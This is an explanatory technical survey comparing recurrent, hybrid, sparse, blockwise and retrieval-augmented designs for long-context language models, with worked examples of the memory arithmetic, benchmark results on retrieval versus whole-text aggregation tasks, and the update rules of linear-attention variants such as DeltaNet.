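# Recurrent models, blockwise attention and retrieval augmentation for long contexts: performance on finding details and on understanding the whole text

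## What makes long contexts expensive, and how can the cost be cut?

A language model is a program that continues text. It predicts each new token, roughly a short word or part of a word, from its context, which is all the tokens it has received or produced so far. The context can be as short as a one-line question or as long as a novel, a company's codebase, or the log of an AI agent that has been working for hours. Most language models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017 in which every token can draw directly on every earlier token. The operation that makes this possible, full attention, needs a lot of computing resources when the context is long.

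Developers have tried three main approaches to reducing the computation. Recurrent models compress the past into a memory of fixed size. Blockwise methods split attention into pieces, or let each token attend to only some of the earlier ones. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) first searches the text, then gives the model only the passages it finds. Most of these methods reduce computation by skipping part of the text or keeping less detail about it, and how much that harms performance depends on the task. In a retrieval task, such as finding the termination date in a contract, one sentence contains the answer. Counting how often two characters in a novel meet is a holistic task, because the answer depends on a large part of the text.

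### How full attention works

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, usually several dozen. Each layer has a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately, and attention, which moves information between tokens.

To do this, the layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query of the current token with the key of every token up to that point, by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The sum is a score, and it is high when query and key point in the same direction. The layer divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors, to keep them in a manageable range. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive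 weights that add up to 1, and the output for the token is the average of the values under those weights. With the queries of all tokens as the rows of a matrix Q, and the keys and values likewise in K and V, the whole operation fits on one line:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The formula doesn't show that the model blanks out the scores of later tokens, so that no token can draw on text that comes after it. A layer also runs the operation many times in parallel with different matrices, and each copy is called a head.

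Suppose a document contains the sentence "The spare key is under the blue pot" on page 3 and the question "Where is the spare key?" on page 300. An attention head can put nearly all its weight on the tokens for "blue pot", so its output at the question consists almost entirely of their values, however much text lies between. This makes full attention very good at finding details, but it requires keeping the keys and values of all earlier tokens.

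### Where the cost comes from

A model works in two phases with different computational demands. In the first, prefill, it reads the input. Each token is compared with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, so an input of n tokens takes 1 + 2 + … + n comparisons, or about n²/2, in every head of every layer. An input of 32K tokens (32,768) takes about 540 million comparisons. An input of 1M tokens (1,048,576) is 32 times longer and takes about 550 billion, or 1,024 times as many.

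The work done by the feed-forward networks grows only in proportion to n. They can take more computation than attention in a short prompt, but attention takes more in a long one. NVIDIA's *Co-Designing Sparse Attention for Efficient Long-Context Inference* (2026) reports that in DeepSeek-R1, which uses full attention, attention took 91% of a layer's prefill time at 128K tokens.

The second phase is decoding, in which the model produces its output one token at a time. Each new token brings one new query, which the layer compares with n keys, so the work per token grows with n rather than n². This holds only because the model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens. Later text cannot change them, so the model computes them once and stores them in the key-value cache. Without the cache, it would have to process the entire text again for each new token. However, the cache takes up more memory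 with every token, and the chip has to read all of it to produce the next token.

In a layer with 8 key-value heads of 128 dimensions each, a common configuration, every token adds 8 × 128 = 1,024 numbers to the store for its keys and another 1,024 for its values. At 2 bytes per number, this comes to 4,096 bytes per token. A context of 32K tokens therefore takes 128 MiB per layer (a MiB is about a million bytes), and a context of 1M tokens takes 4 GiB per layer. A model with 32 such layers needs 128 GiB to hold a single million-token conversation, on top of the memory for the model itself.

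This configuration already saves memory because several query heads share each set of keys and values. If all 32 heads of the layer had their own, the cache at 32K tokens would take 512 MiB, according to *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) in which three out of four layers are recurrent, of a type called Gated DeltaNet. Each recurrent layer has a state of 30 heads with 96 × 192 numbers each instead of a cache. This state takes 1.05 MiB regardless of how much text the model has read. The attention layer of the worked example uses that much memory after 270 tokens, about one long paragraph. It needs 121 times as much memory as the recurrent layer at 32K tokens, and nearly 3,900 times as much at 1M.

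### Three remedies and what they save

A recurrent model stores only a state, which it updates as it reads each token in order and uses to predict the next token without going back to the text. Each step takes the same amount of compute at any context length, so prefill compute grows in proportion to n, and the compute per decoded token stays constant. State-space models and linear attention developed separately, but both work this way. Once the state has lost a detail, the model cannot look it up, so many developers build hybrid models that keep attention in some of the layers. A hybrid with attention in a quarter of its layers still has a cache that grows with n, but the cache is a quarter of the size it would be with attention in every layer.

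Methods that restrict attention instead keep all or most of the cache and read less of it. In isolated-block attention, the model cuts an input of n tokens into blocks of b tokens and encodes each block separately, so prefill takes about nb/2 comparisons. With blocks of 4,096 tokens and an input of 1M, this is 256 times fewer than full attention needs. The answer's tokens still attend to the stored keys and values of all blocks, so decoding takes no less computation. In sparse attention, each token attends to only k of the earlier tokens, typically a few thousand. To pick them, the usual design has a small scoring module, the indexer, that still compares every query with every key. Each comparison takes less computation than in full attention, so the quadratic term shrinks but remains. In the prefill of DeepSeek-V3.2, which uses sparse attention, NVIDIA attributes 47% of a layer's time at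 128K tokens to scoring and selection, and 24% to the attention that follows.

Exact blockwise attention is full attention with the sums done in a different order. The chip works through the keys and values one block at a time and keeps running totals, so the result is mathematically the same as if it had handled them all at once. This saves working memory because the chip never has to write out the full table of scores, which for 1M tokens has about a trillion entries per head and would take up about 2 TiB at 2 bytes each. Several devices can also share the work, each with its own blocks, but the total number of comparisons doesn't change.

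RAG shortens the input without changing attention. The full text is split into passages, stored outside the model and indexed for search. For each question, the search returns the passages that seem most relevant, and the model reads only those, so it can't use any passage the search misses. Ten passages of 500 tokens make an input of 5,000 tokens, which requires 12.5 million comparisons per head instead of 550 billion. Building the index takes longer for a longer text, but one index works for any number of questions.

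The table shows how each cost grows with the text length n. The block length is b, sparse attention selects k tokens, and the retrieved passages contain m tokens.

| Design | Prefill compute | Compute per decoded token | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | n² | n | cache grows with n |
| Exact blockwise attention | n² | n | cache grows with n; little working memory, and devices can share the load |
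| Isolated-block attention | n × b | n | cache grows with n |
| Sparse attention | n × k, plus n² cheap comparisons for selection | k, plus n cheap comparisons | cache grows with n, more slowly if the model also compresses it |
| Recurrent model | n | constant | fixed state |
| Hybrid model | n² in the attention layers, n in the others | n in the attention layers, constant in the others | cache in the attention layers only |
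| RAG | m² | m | cache grows with m; search index outside the model |

These are growth rates, and the constant factors also matter a good deal. The differences between the rows may be too small to notice at a few thousand tokens, but at a million they determine whether anyone can afford to run the model.

### A claim about which remedy suits which task

If methods for processing long contexts more efficiently lose different information, they should fail on different tasks. Zi Yang of Google DeepMind proposes a version of this idea in *Retrieval or Holistic Understanding?* (2024). The paper distinguishes retrieval, where the model has to find one or a few relevant pieces among irrelevant text, from holistic understanding, where a large part of the text matters and often its order too. Yang concludes that divide-and-conquer methods, such as blockwise parallel attention, can make a transformer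 much more efficient without harming retrieval, but that their performance on holistic tasks is in doubt. Recurrent models "are believed more suited for holistic understanding, despite recent underperformance". Yang considers retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) suitable for tasks that need a balance of the two.

The claim is plausible but thinly supported. It comes from the introduction to a paper on how to sort existing benchmark tasks into the two kinds, and the paper's experiments do not compare architectures. The case for recurrent models rests mostly on what is "believed". The opposite is just as plausible, since a summary of fixed size may be a poor basis for an answer that depends on thousands of scattered facts. Blockwise parallel attention is an exact method, so it returns what full attention would return on every task, including holistic ones. Yang's doubt can therefore apply only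 to methods that keep the blocks separate or skip some of them.

### What developers build in late 2026

Contexts of a million tokens were a selling point not long ago but are now common, even among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports the latest example, a fairly small model released on December 4. A model that accepts a million tokens may not use all of them well. Hardly any open models with published designs reach this length with full attention in every layer.

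Some models are hybrids, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.5 from February 2026, which combines Gated DeltaNet layers with attention layers. The hosted version accepts 1M tokens by default. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* reports that it decodes 8.6 times as fast as the earlier Qwen3-Max with a 32K context and 19 times as fast with 256K. Qwen3-Max is much larger, with over a trillion parameters against 397 billion, so the hybrid design can't explain the whole gap. But the gap widens as the context grows, as one would expect from a smaller cache.

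Qwen's model card for the 4-billion-parameter version lists 32 layers in a repeating pattern of three recurrent layers and one attention layer. Each attention layer has 4 key-value heads of 256 dimensions. At 2 bytes per number, each of these layers stores 4,096 bytes per token, the same as in the worked example. At 262,144 tokens, the longest context the model supports without an extension method, the eight attention layers need 8 GiB of cache. If all 32 layers used attention, they would need 32 GiB. The 24 recurrent layers add about 24 MiB, if they also use 2 bytes per number.

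The same design also works in a very large model. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 2.8 trillion parameters, a million-token context and recurrent layers of the company's own design, called Kimi Delta Attention. About every fourth layer uses attention instead, according to the layout in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*.

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, uses compression and sparse attention in its current models, with no recurrent layers. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens into one. In some layers, each token reads only a selection of the merged entries. At 1M tokens, the larger version, V4-Pro, needs 27% of the compute per token and 10% of the cache of DeepSeek-V3.2, which already used sparse attention. The cache is about 2% as large as that of a baseline with 8 key-value heads of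 128 dimensions. In the worked example, this would reduce the cache from 4 GiB per layer to roughly 80 MiB.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, also a million-token model, combines both remedies, recurrence and sparse attention. Raschka, in *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, counts 34 recurrent layers and 11 sparse-attention layers, whereas Kimi's models pair recurrence with full attention. The developer's page on *GLM-5.3-Flash* reports 3.01 times less attention compute and a cache 4.44 times smaller than in GLM-5.3. According to the same page, the cache per layer is still slightly larger than in Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so combining the two remedies does not necessarily save more than applying one thoroughly.

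A few developers have models that accept well over a million tokens. The company Subquadratic sells a sparse-attention model with a context of 4M tokens. *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (Subquadratic, 2026) reports that the first token of the answer arrives after 10.28 seconds for an input of 1M tokens and after 45 seconds for 4M. The wait is thus 4.4 times as long for four times the text, while a purely quadratic cost would make it 16 times as long.

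As compute has fallen, memory has become the tighter constraint. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that lengthening the context 256-fold, from 4K to 1M tokens, raises the compute per decoded token by only a quarter. It describes storing and moving the cache as an increasingly prominent bottleneck, especially for agents, which read far more than they write and repeatedly return to the same long history. DeepSeek has cut the part of the cache that grows with the text to 890 bytes per token for the entire model, less than a quarter of what a single layer takes in the worked example. According to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026), MiniMax moves much of its new M4 model's cache from the accelerator's memory to solid-state drives, keeping only frequently used data close to the accelerator.

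## Which tasks need a single passage, and which need the whole text?

Researchers have to sort tasks into retrieval and holistic ones before they can check whether some designs suit the first kind and others the second. This is difficult because a benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing models, can give the model a 100,000-token report and ask only for details that a single paragraph contains. Labels such as "question answering" also cover both kinds. Yang therefore sorts the questions automatically, with a method called DOLCE (Differentiate Our Long Context Evaluation Tasks).

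### How DOLCE sorts questions

If a model can answer a question from a short excerpt, the question doesn't need the whole text. Yang divides each text into units, usually sentences, and takes excerpts of 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 units and so on from throughout the text. A probing model, Gemini 1.5 Flash in the main experiment, receives the question with one excerpt at a time and may reply that it cannot answer. This gives the shares of right answers, wrong answers and refusals for each excerpt length.

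The pattern then has to be explained by two numbers: λ, the length of the shortest stretch of text that is enough to give an answer, and k, the number of places where such a stretch occurs. Only long excerpts help when λ is large, while a large k means that even a short excerpt from a random place often contains what the model needs.

Take a text of 10 sentences, an excerpt of 5, and evidence that consists of 2 adjacent sentences and occurs once. The evidence can start at 9 places, and 4 of them put it entirely inside the excerpt, so a perfect reader answers with probability 4/9, or 44%. In general, for a text of L units and an excerpt of C units, the probability is

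$$\pi(\lambda,k;L,C)=1-\frac{\text{combinations in which the excerpt misses every copy}}{\binom{L-k\lambda+k}{k}\,(L-C+1)}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to place the k copies multiplied by the number of excerpt positions. If the two-sentence evidence occurs twice, there are 28 placements and 6 excerpt positions, or 168 combinations. In 40 of them the excerpt contains neither copy in full, so the probability that it contains at least one is 1 − 40/168, or 76%, compared with 44% for a single copy. Yang can work backwards from success rates to λ and k because the probability is this sensitive to the number of copies.

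Unlike a perfect reader, a real model may guess, misread, or have learned the answer in training. Yang accounts for this with a mixture model, which treats each reply as coming from one of two sources. The "oracle" answers correctly when the excerpt contains a full copy of the evidence, but may answer wrongly when the excerpt is shorter than λ. For example, if the question is which topic a conversation covered first, and the excerpt contains only the second topic, even a careful reader will name the second. The "noise" source produces right answers, wrong answers and refusals at fixed rates, whatever the excerpt contains. A fitting procedure alternates between estimating which replies were noise and choosing, from a short list of candidates, the λ and k that make the observed replies most probable.

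Summaries and other answers that can earn partial credit need a different version, in which λ is the number of separate facts, each one unit long and located anywhere in the text. The score should rise with the share of these facts that the excerpt covers.

The fitted values put each question into one of five categories:

| Category | λ | k | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. No context needed | 0 | 0 | Many general-knowledge questions in the TriviaQA task |
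| II. Easy | short | many | Why might one not want to live in the universe of this story? |
| III. Retrieval | short | few | What was the revenue growth of the Surgical Product segment? |
| IV. Balanced | medium | any | Why would one character frame another for stealing an egg? |
| V. Holistic | longer than the longest excerpt | any | How many sentences does this story have? |

The question about the story's universe is easy because hints appear throughout the story. Gemini answered it 23% of the time from a single sentence and 92% of the time from 20 sentences.

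### What came out, and how far to trust it

Yang applied the method to 44 tasks from three benchmark collections. The share of questions classed as retrieval ranged from 0% to 67% across tasks, and the share classed as holistic ranged from 0% to 90%. Questions about meetings had the highest share of retrieval. One, for example, asked how much extra money the Welsh Government had committed to people arriving from Ukraine. Counting passages and completing code were among the most holistic tasks, and summarizing government reports was also mostly holistic. Question answering over long documents often fell in between, because the model has to find several points and then combine them.

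This matches common sense, which is somewhat reassuring because no human annotators checked the estimates. A second probing model, PaLM 2-S, agreed with Gemini only moderately. The median rank correlation across tasks was 0.43 for λ and 0.41 for k, where 1 would mean that both models put the questions in the same order and 0 that the orders were unrelated. Some of the disagreement arose because PaLM 2-S did not follow the required answer format in one task, which counted against it, and could answer 15% of the questions in a reading-comprehension task without the text, against 1% for Gemini. The labels can be used to describe the tendencies of whole tasks, but the I-to-V labels for single questions are not very reliable.

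The holistic category also includes questions that the probing model can't answer. Yang prints the full results for two typical questions in the category, and Gemini declined to answer both even when given the complete text. One was the sentence count. The other asked whether a property company has a greater market share in leasing than in capital markets, which the transcript never discloses. When a model fails at every length, the best fit is a λ as long as the text. A high holistic share can therefore mean either that a task needs the whole text or that it was too hard for a mid-sized model from 2024.

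A more serious problem is that the right-or-wrong version of the method assumes that all the evidence for an answer forms one unbroken stretch. Suppose a text of 100 sentences gives the year of a mayor's election in sentence 10 and the year of a hurricane in sentence 90, and the question is which came first. Two sentences are enough to answer it, but no excerpt shorter than 81 sentences contains both. The method would set λ near 81 and, if the longest excerpt had 50 sentences, classify the question as holistic. But a search engine or two attention heads could find both sentences, so for choosing an architecture, the question belongs with the retrieval tasks. Yang mentions evidence with gaps as a possible extension. The partial-credit version already allows scattered facts, but it doesn't apply to questions with a single right answer.

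### How much information, and how hard to find

The mayor and the hurricane come from Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, a position paper that uses two scales instead of one. Scope is the amount of information an answer requires. Dispersion is how hard that information is to find, and it rises when the relevant text is obscure, when it lies between irrelevant passages, or when it occurs in few places. Their example is the Wikipedia article on New York City:

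- The estimated population has small scope and low dispersion.
- The number of syllables in the article has large scope, since every word counts, but low dispersion, since nothing is hidden.
- Whether the mayor's election came before or after Hurricane Sandy has small scope and somewhat higher dispersion.
- What makes the city prominent on the world stage is demanding on both scales.

In these terms, λ mixes scope with distance, so it is misleading for tasks that need two far-apart facts, and k measures one part of dispersion. The two scales are also more useful for comparing architectures than a single scale from retrieval to holistic tasks, because they separate two kinds of difficulty. Large scope should be hard for a model with a fixed-size state, while a search step should work less well when the relevant text doesn't resemble the question.

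Goldman and colleagues placed existing tasks on the scales by judgement rather than measurement. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) quantify the scales in *Beyond Context Length*. They define scope as the share of the text that is evidence, and dispersion as the share of the remaining text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. The mayor question has a scope of 2% and a dispersion of 79/98, or 0.81, which now distinguish it from a sentence count. However, this version of dispersion measures only distance, so a clue in a subordinate clause counts the same as an obvious one. A third measure, reasoning depth, is the number of steps that depend on one another.

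The study applied the measures to 6,550 questions about texts of 32K to 256K tokens and tested four models from 2026. Within a task, performance was 2.1 percentage points lower at the upper quartile of scope than at the lower quartile. The corresponding drop was 1.6 points for depth, 1.1 for dispersion and 1.7 for text length. The drop with length was larger when the evidence was dispersed (2.0 points) than when it was close together (1.1). The paper's abstract describes performance as degrading "sharply", which is a strong word for such differences, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did slightly better on questions with a larger scope. But in half of the questions, the evidence makes up less than 0.66% of the text, so the study compares small scopes with slightly larger ones and provides little evidence about tasks that need most of the text.

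*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports larger effects. Several leading models did well on its synthetic tasks at 128K tokens, but their scores all fell steeply when the researchers made the questions harder.

### What the common tests measure

Seven tests are common in comparisons of long-context models, and the table places them on the two scales. The placements involve some judgement and draw on comparisons by Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues in *OOLONG* (2025) and by Pham, Nguyen and colleagues in *LongHarness Bench* (2026).

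| Test | What the model has to do | How much text it needs | How scattered or hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle-in-a-haystack | Find one planted sentence (the "needle") in unrelated text | One sentence | One place, easy to recognise |
| RULER | 13 tasks, from needles to word counts | One sentence to the whole text | Mostly easy to recognise |
| BABILong | Reason over short facts planted in novels | A few sentences | Scattered, but unlike the text around them |
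| MRCR | Return, say, the second poem on a topic from a long conversation | A few replies | Among very similar replies |
| HELMET | Recall, question answering and summarisation | One passage to the whole text | Varies, high for summaries |
| LongBench v2 | Answer human-written questions about documents, dialogues and code | Usually a few passages | Scattered |
| Oolong | Classify and count many entries or events | Most or all of it | Everywhere |

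RULER results need the most careful interpretation, because developers usually report a single average, and a high average is mainly evidence of good retrieval. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) lists four groups of tasks: retrieval, multi-hop tracing (following a chain of references), aggregation and question answering. In the breakdown in *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026), 8 of the 13 tasks are needle tasks and only 2 require counting words across the text, so a model could score zero on both counting tasks and still average about 85%. The counting tasks also use long lists of words, so they have a large scope, but the information they require is not hard to find.

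BABILong adds reasoning to the search. Its 20 task types include chaining facts, deduction, counting and keeping track of lists, and the texts can run to 10M tokens. However, the number of relevant facts stays small while the novel around them grows, so it tests whether a model can ignore distractions more than whether it understands the whole text. MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution) makes the search itself harder. The conversation contains 2, 4 or 8 replies to near-identical requests, so the model can't find the right one just by spotting a sentence that looks out of place, and has to do some counting.

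In 2024, Yen, Gao and colleagues ran dozens of models through their HELMET benchmark suite and found that scores on synthetic needle tasks do not reliably predict scores on tasks that resemble real use. The different groups of realistic tasks also correlate only weakly with one another. So it's risky to infer from a perfect needle score that an architecture loses nothing, or from one good summarisation score that it understands whole texts in general.

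### Counting across the whole text: Oolong

Summarization is the obvious task that needs the whole text, but summaries are hard to grade. Bertsch and colleagues built Oolong so that answers are easy to check but still depend on most of the text. Its synthetic part, Oolong-synth, combines short items from ten existing classification datasets, such as text messages that may be spam, news headlines and film reviews. Each item comes with a date and a user ID but without its label. The model has to work out the labels and then answer questions such as which label is the most frequent, how a certain user's entries are distributed, or whether a label became more common after a certain date. A 128K-token context holds roughly 2,000 text messages. For numerical answers, the score is 0.75 to the power of the error, so a count off by three scores 42%.

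The other part, Oolong-real, uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours per episode. Fans have recorded by hand how often the players rolled dice and cast spells. To answer the questions, a model must work out such totals for one or more episodes from natural conversation full of jokes, digressions and later corrections.

Models do well on the synthetic part while the text is short, and then fall steadily:

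| Oolong-synth score (%) | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 70.6 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 84.5 | 76.1 | 61.2 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 62.8 | 55.7 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 55.8 | 41.3 | 41.4 | 34.4 | 30.5 |

On the transcripts, Gemini 3 Pro's score falls from 64.7% with one episode (55K tokens) to 54.1% with three (175K), and GPT-5's falls from 58.7% to 36.5%.

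Part of the fall comes from models failing to give an answer, rather than from how they store or read their context. Some models try to label every entry in their reasoning and run out of output tokens before answering. This happened to Gemini 3 Pro on 45% of the synthetic questions at 256K tokens but only 12% at 512K, and nobody has explained the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored below random guessing at every length for much the same reason. Other models decline the task as impossible. GPT-5.2, which does very well on MRCR, attempted only 32% of the questions at 256K and scored far below the older GPT-5.

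But models also struggle to add up information. GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions at 256K and got fewer than half of those right. In another experiment, Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct label next to every entry, so that four models only had to pick the relevant entries and count them. Scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain didn't grow consistently with length. Labelling errors therefore explain little of the decline.

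Most of the table can't show how well full attention works, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how attention works in their models. The small open model in the last row, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, is better evidence because it uses full attention in every layer, and it loses almost half its score between 8K and 128K tokens. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3 Coder 480B, a much larger open model with full attention. The model's accuracy on questions that combine information from several documents fell from 93% at 32K tokens to 61% at 200K. Across all the models in the study, accuracy fell most with length on this kind of question. Keeping every key and value gives a model access to the whole text, but it doesn't guarantee that the model can combine what is there. A recurrent or sparse model that scores 45% on a long counting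 task may be no worse than the model it is meant to replace, so such scores are hard to interpret without a comparison to a full-attention model of similar size and training.

### Scores of newer models

Models from 2026 still show the gap between finding and counting. Sandlund gave GPT-5.4 complete texts of increasing length and ran both RULER and Oolong-synth:

| GPT-5.4, full text (%) | 10K | 20K | 40K | 80K | 160K | 320K |
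|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 95.4 | 93.8 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 92.9 | 95.4 |
| Oolong-synth | 71.8 | 66.6 | 60.0 | 53.9 | 55.6 | 47.9 |

The samples are small, with 65 RULER problems and 30 Oolong problems per length, so chance could easily move a single Oolong score by nine points. The overall trend is still clear. RULER alone shows no change in this model's performance when the text is 32 times as long.

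Pham and colleagues measured 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, on 50 Oolong-synth questions at 128K tokens. GPT-5 had scored 46% at that length and Gemini 3 Pro 62%. With only 50 questions, Sol's true figure could be some 13 points higher or lower, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so this score doesn't show the limit of what current models can do. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists 91.5% for Sol on MRCR, and only 41.3% for Luna, a cheaper model in the same family. Sol again did much better on retrieval than on aggregation, though the comparison is rough because the test lengths may differ.

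Scope is only one of the things that make a long text difficult. Sol scored just 62% on a subset of LongBench v2, where a few passages usually suffice but the questions take more thought. Pham and colleagues also designed their own tasks, and Sol's results on these varied widely when it read the full text directly. In one task, the model has to follow an eight-step calculation through 320 shuffled records, where the result of each step identifies the next record. Sol got 94% of these completely right. In another, it has to find the 15 of 700 memos that contradict something other memos establish, and no contradiction is visible in a single memo. Sol found the exact set in 44% of cases. The grading exaggerates the contrast, because missing one memo makes the whole answer wrong. If the misses were independent and there were no false alarms, a model that caught each memo with 95% probability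 would get a perfect set only about 46% of the time.

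## How do recurrent models remember, and how much can they hold?

Most recurrent layers in current models are variants of linear attention, a simplified form of full attention from 2020. Their state is a table of numbers that every token adds to and every prediction reads from. The variants differ mainly in what they erase from the table before writing to it. The table's fixed size limits how much it can hold, and researchers have recently measured that limit.

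### From full attention to a running sum

For a single token t, and without the scaling factor √d, the output of full attention is

$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t}\frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_i)}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t^\top k_j)}\,v_i$$

The exponential forces the model to keep every key. It acts on the query and the key together, so the layer can't add up any part of the sum before it has the query. Linear attention drops the softmax and uses the scores themselves as weights. As Lindqvist and Orvieto show in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026), one can then regroup the terms:

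$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t}(q_t^\top k_i)\,v_i=\Big(\sum_{i\le t}k_i v_i^\top\Big)^{\top} q_t$$

The sum in brackets doesn't contain the query, so the layer can build it up while it reads. Each term is a table whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of the key times the b-th number of the value. If S stands for the running sum, the whole layer comes down to one step for writing and one for reading:

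$$S_t=S_{t-1}+k_t v_t^\top,\qquad o_t=S_t^\top q_t$$

The state S has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers per head when keys and values have 128 dimensions. After adding a token's key and value to the state, the layer can discard them.

The layer also needs a way to join neighbouring tokens. In a phone list, the name should become the key and the number after it the value, but they are different tokens. Most designs therefore mix each token with the few before it, using a short convolution before the state update. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, removed the convolution from a small recurrent model that had learned to recall pairs almost perfectly, and the model failed completely.

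### What happens when two keys overlap

Suppose a layer with two-dimensional keys and values stores two pairs. The first key is k₁ = (1, 0) with the value v₁ = (1, 0), and the second key is k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) with the value v₂ = (0, 1). Both keys have length 1, and their product is 0.6, so they partly point in the same direction. The state is the sum of the two tables:

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0.6\\0&0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.6\\0&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

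A query equal to k₁ should return v₁, but it returns (1, 0.6), which is v₁ + 0.6v₂. A query equal to k₂ returns v₂ + 0.6v₁. Each answer includes some of the other value, in proportion to the overlap between the keys. If k₂ had been (0, 1), at a right angle to k₁, both answers would have been exact.

Full attention also mixes values, but scaling up the query can concentrate the weight on one of them. With the query 20k₁, the softmax puts 99.97% of the weight on v₁. Linear attention returns 20v₁ + 12v₂ for that query, which has the same ratio of v₁ to v₂ as the result for k₁.

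A state with d-dimensional keys can hold at most d of them at right angles to each other. Storing more makes some interference inevitable, as Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triadic Linear Attention*, but the interference grows gradually. Two random keys in 128 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.09, so a head can store more than 128 pairs if the model can still identify the strongest value in the mixture.

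### Decay and the delta rule

One way to limit interference is to let old content fade. Mamba-2, a design from 2024, multiplies the state by a number between 0 and 1 before each write. The layer computes this number from the current token, so it can fade the state quickly at the start of a new topic and slowly elsewhere. If the number is 0.5 when the second pair of the example arrives, a query for k₂ returns v₂ + 0.3v₁, with half as much interference from v₁ as before. But a query for k₁ now returns 0.5v₁ + 0.6v₂, so the wrong value outweighs the right one.

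Decay weakens old information whether or not it is still useful. A factor of 0.999 per token leaves only 37% of an item after 1,000 tokens and 0.005% after 10,000. Keeping half of it for 16K tokens requires a factor of about 0.99996. Gated linear attention has a separate factor for each row of the state, so some rows can hold information for a long time while others fade quickly.

DeltaNet uses the delta rule, which is more selective. The layer first looks up what the state returns for the new key, and then writes only the difference between that and the new value. A number β between 0 and 1 sets how much of the difference it writes:

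$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_t k_t\big(v_t-S_{t-1}^\top k_t\big)^\top$$

The delta rule works best when a text updates a fact. If the spare key moves from the blue pot to the drawer, plain linear attention returns the sum of both places, whereas the delta rule with β = 1 replaces the old place with the new one. In the example with two overlapping keys, the state returns 0.6v₁ for k₂ before the second write. The layer then writes v₂ − 0.6v₁, so a query for k₂ returns exactly v₂. But a query for the older key, k₁, now returns 0.64v₁ + 0.6v₂, which is slightly worse than without the delta rule.

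Gated DeltaNet combines the two mechanisms. According to *Gated Delta Networks* (2024), it learns associations better than Mamba-2 and clears its memory more flexibly than DeltaNet. Kimi Delta Attention, the recurrent layer in Kimi K3, replaces Gated DeltaNet's single decay factor with one per row. The table gives the rules as Lindqvist and Orvieto list them, where I is the identity matrix, Diag(α) multiplies each row by its own factor, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

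| Design | New state | What it erases |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | $S_{t-1}+k_tv_t^\top$ | Nothing |
| Mamba-2 | $\alpha_tS_{t-1}+k_tv_t^\top$ | The same share of everything in a head |
| Gated linear attention | $\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)S_{t-1}+k_tv_t^\top$ | A different share of each row |
| DeltaNet | $(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top)S_{t-1}+\beta_tk_tv_t^\top$ | What the state returns for the current key |
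| Gated DeltaNet | $\alpha_t(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top)S_{t-1}+\beta_tk_tv_t^\top$ | A share of everything, plus the current key's content |
| Kimi Delta Attention | $(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top)\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)S_{t-1}+\beta_tk_tv_t^\top$ | A share of each row, plus the current key's content |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | $(I-k_t(b_t\odot k_t)^\top)\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)S_{t-1}+k_t(w_t\odot v_t)^\top$ | As above, but with separate controls for erasing and writing |

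The last row comes from *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), which splits β into an erase gate b and a write gate w so that the layer can control how much old content it removes separately from how much new content it adds. All the delta designs in the table still erase at the key where they write. If a text reports that Jones has replaced Smith as treasurer, the layer can write the new fact under Jones but can't selectively remove the old one under Smith. *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) therefore gives the layer a separate address for erasing.

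The state in the example has enough room for both pairs. With the rows (1, 0) and (−0.75, 1.25), it would return exactly v₁ for k₁ and v₂ for k₂, but none of these rules finds those four numbers in a single pass. Gated KalmaNet uses more computation to solve a regression problem at every step, searching for the state that best fits the pairs so far. *Priming* (Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) compared the designs in hybrid models built from the same transformer with the same data. Gated KalmaNet did best on long-context reasoning, followed by Gated DeltaNet and then Mamba-2.

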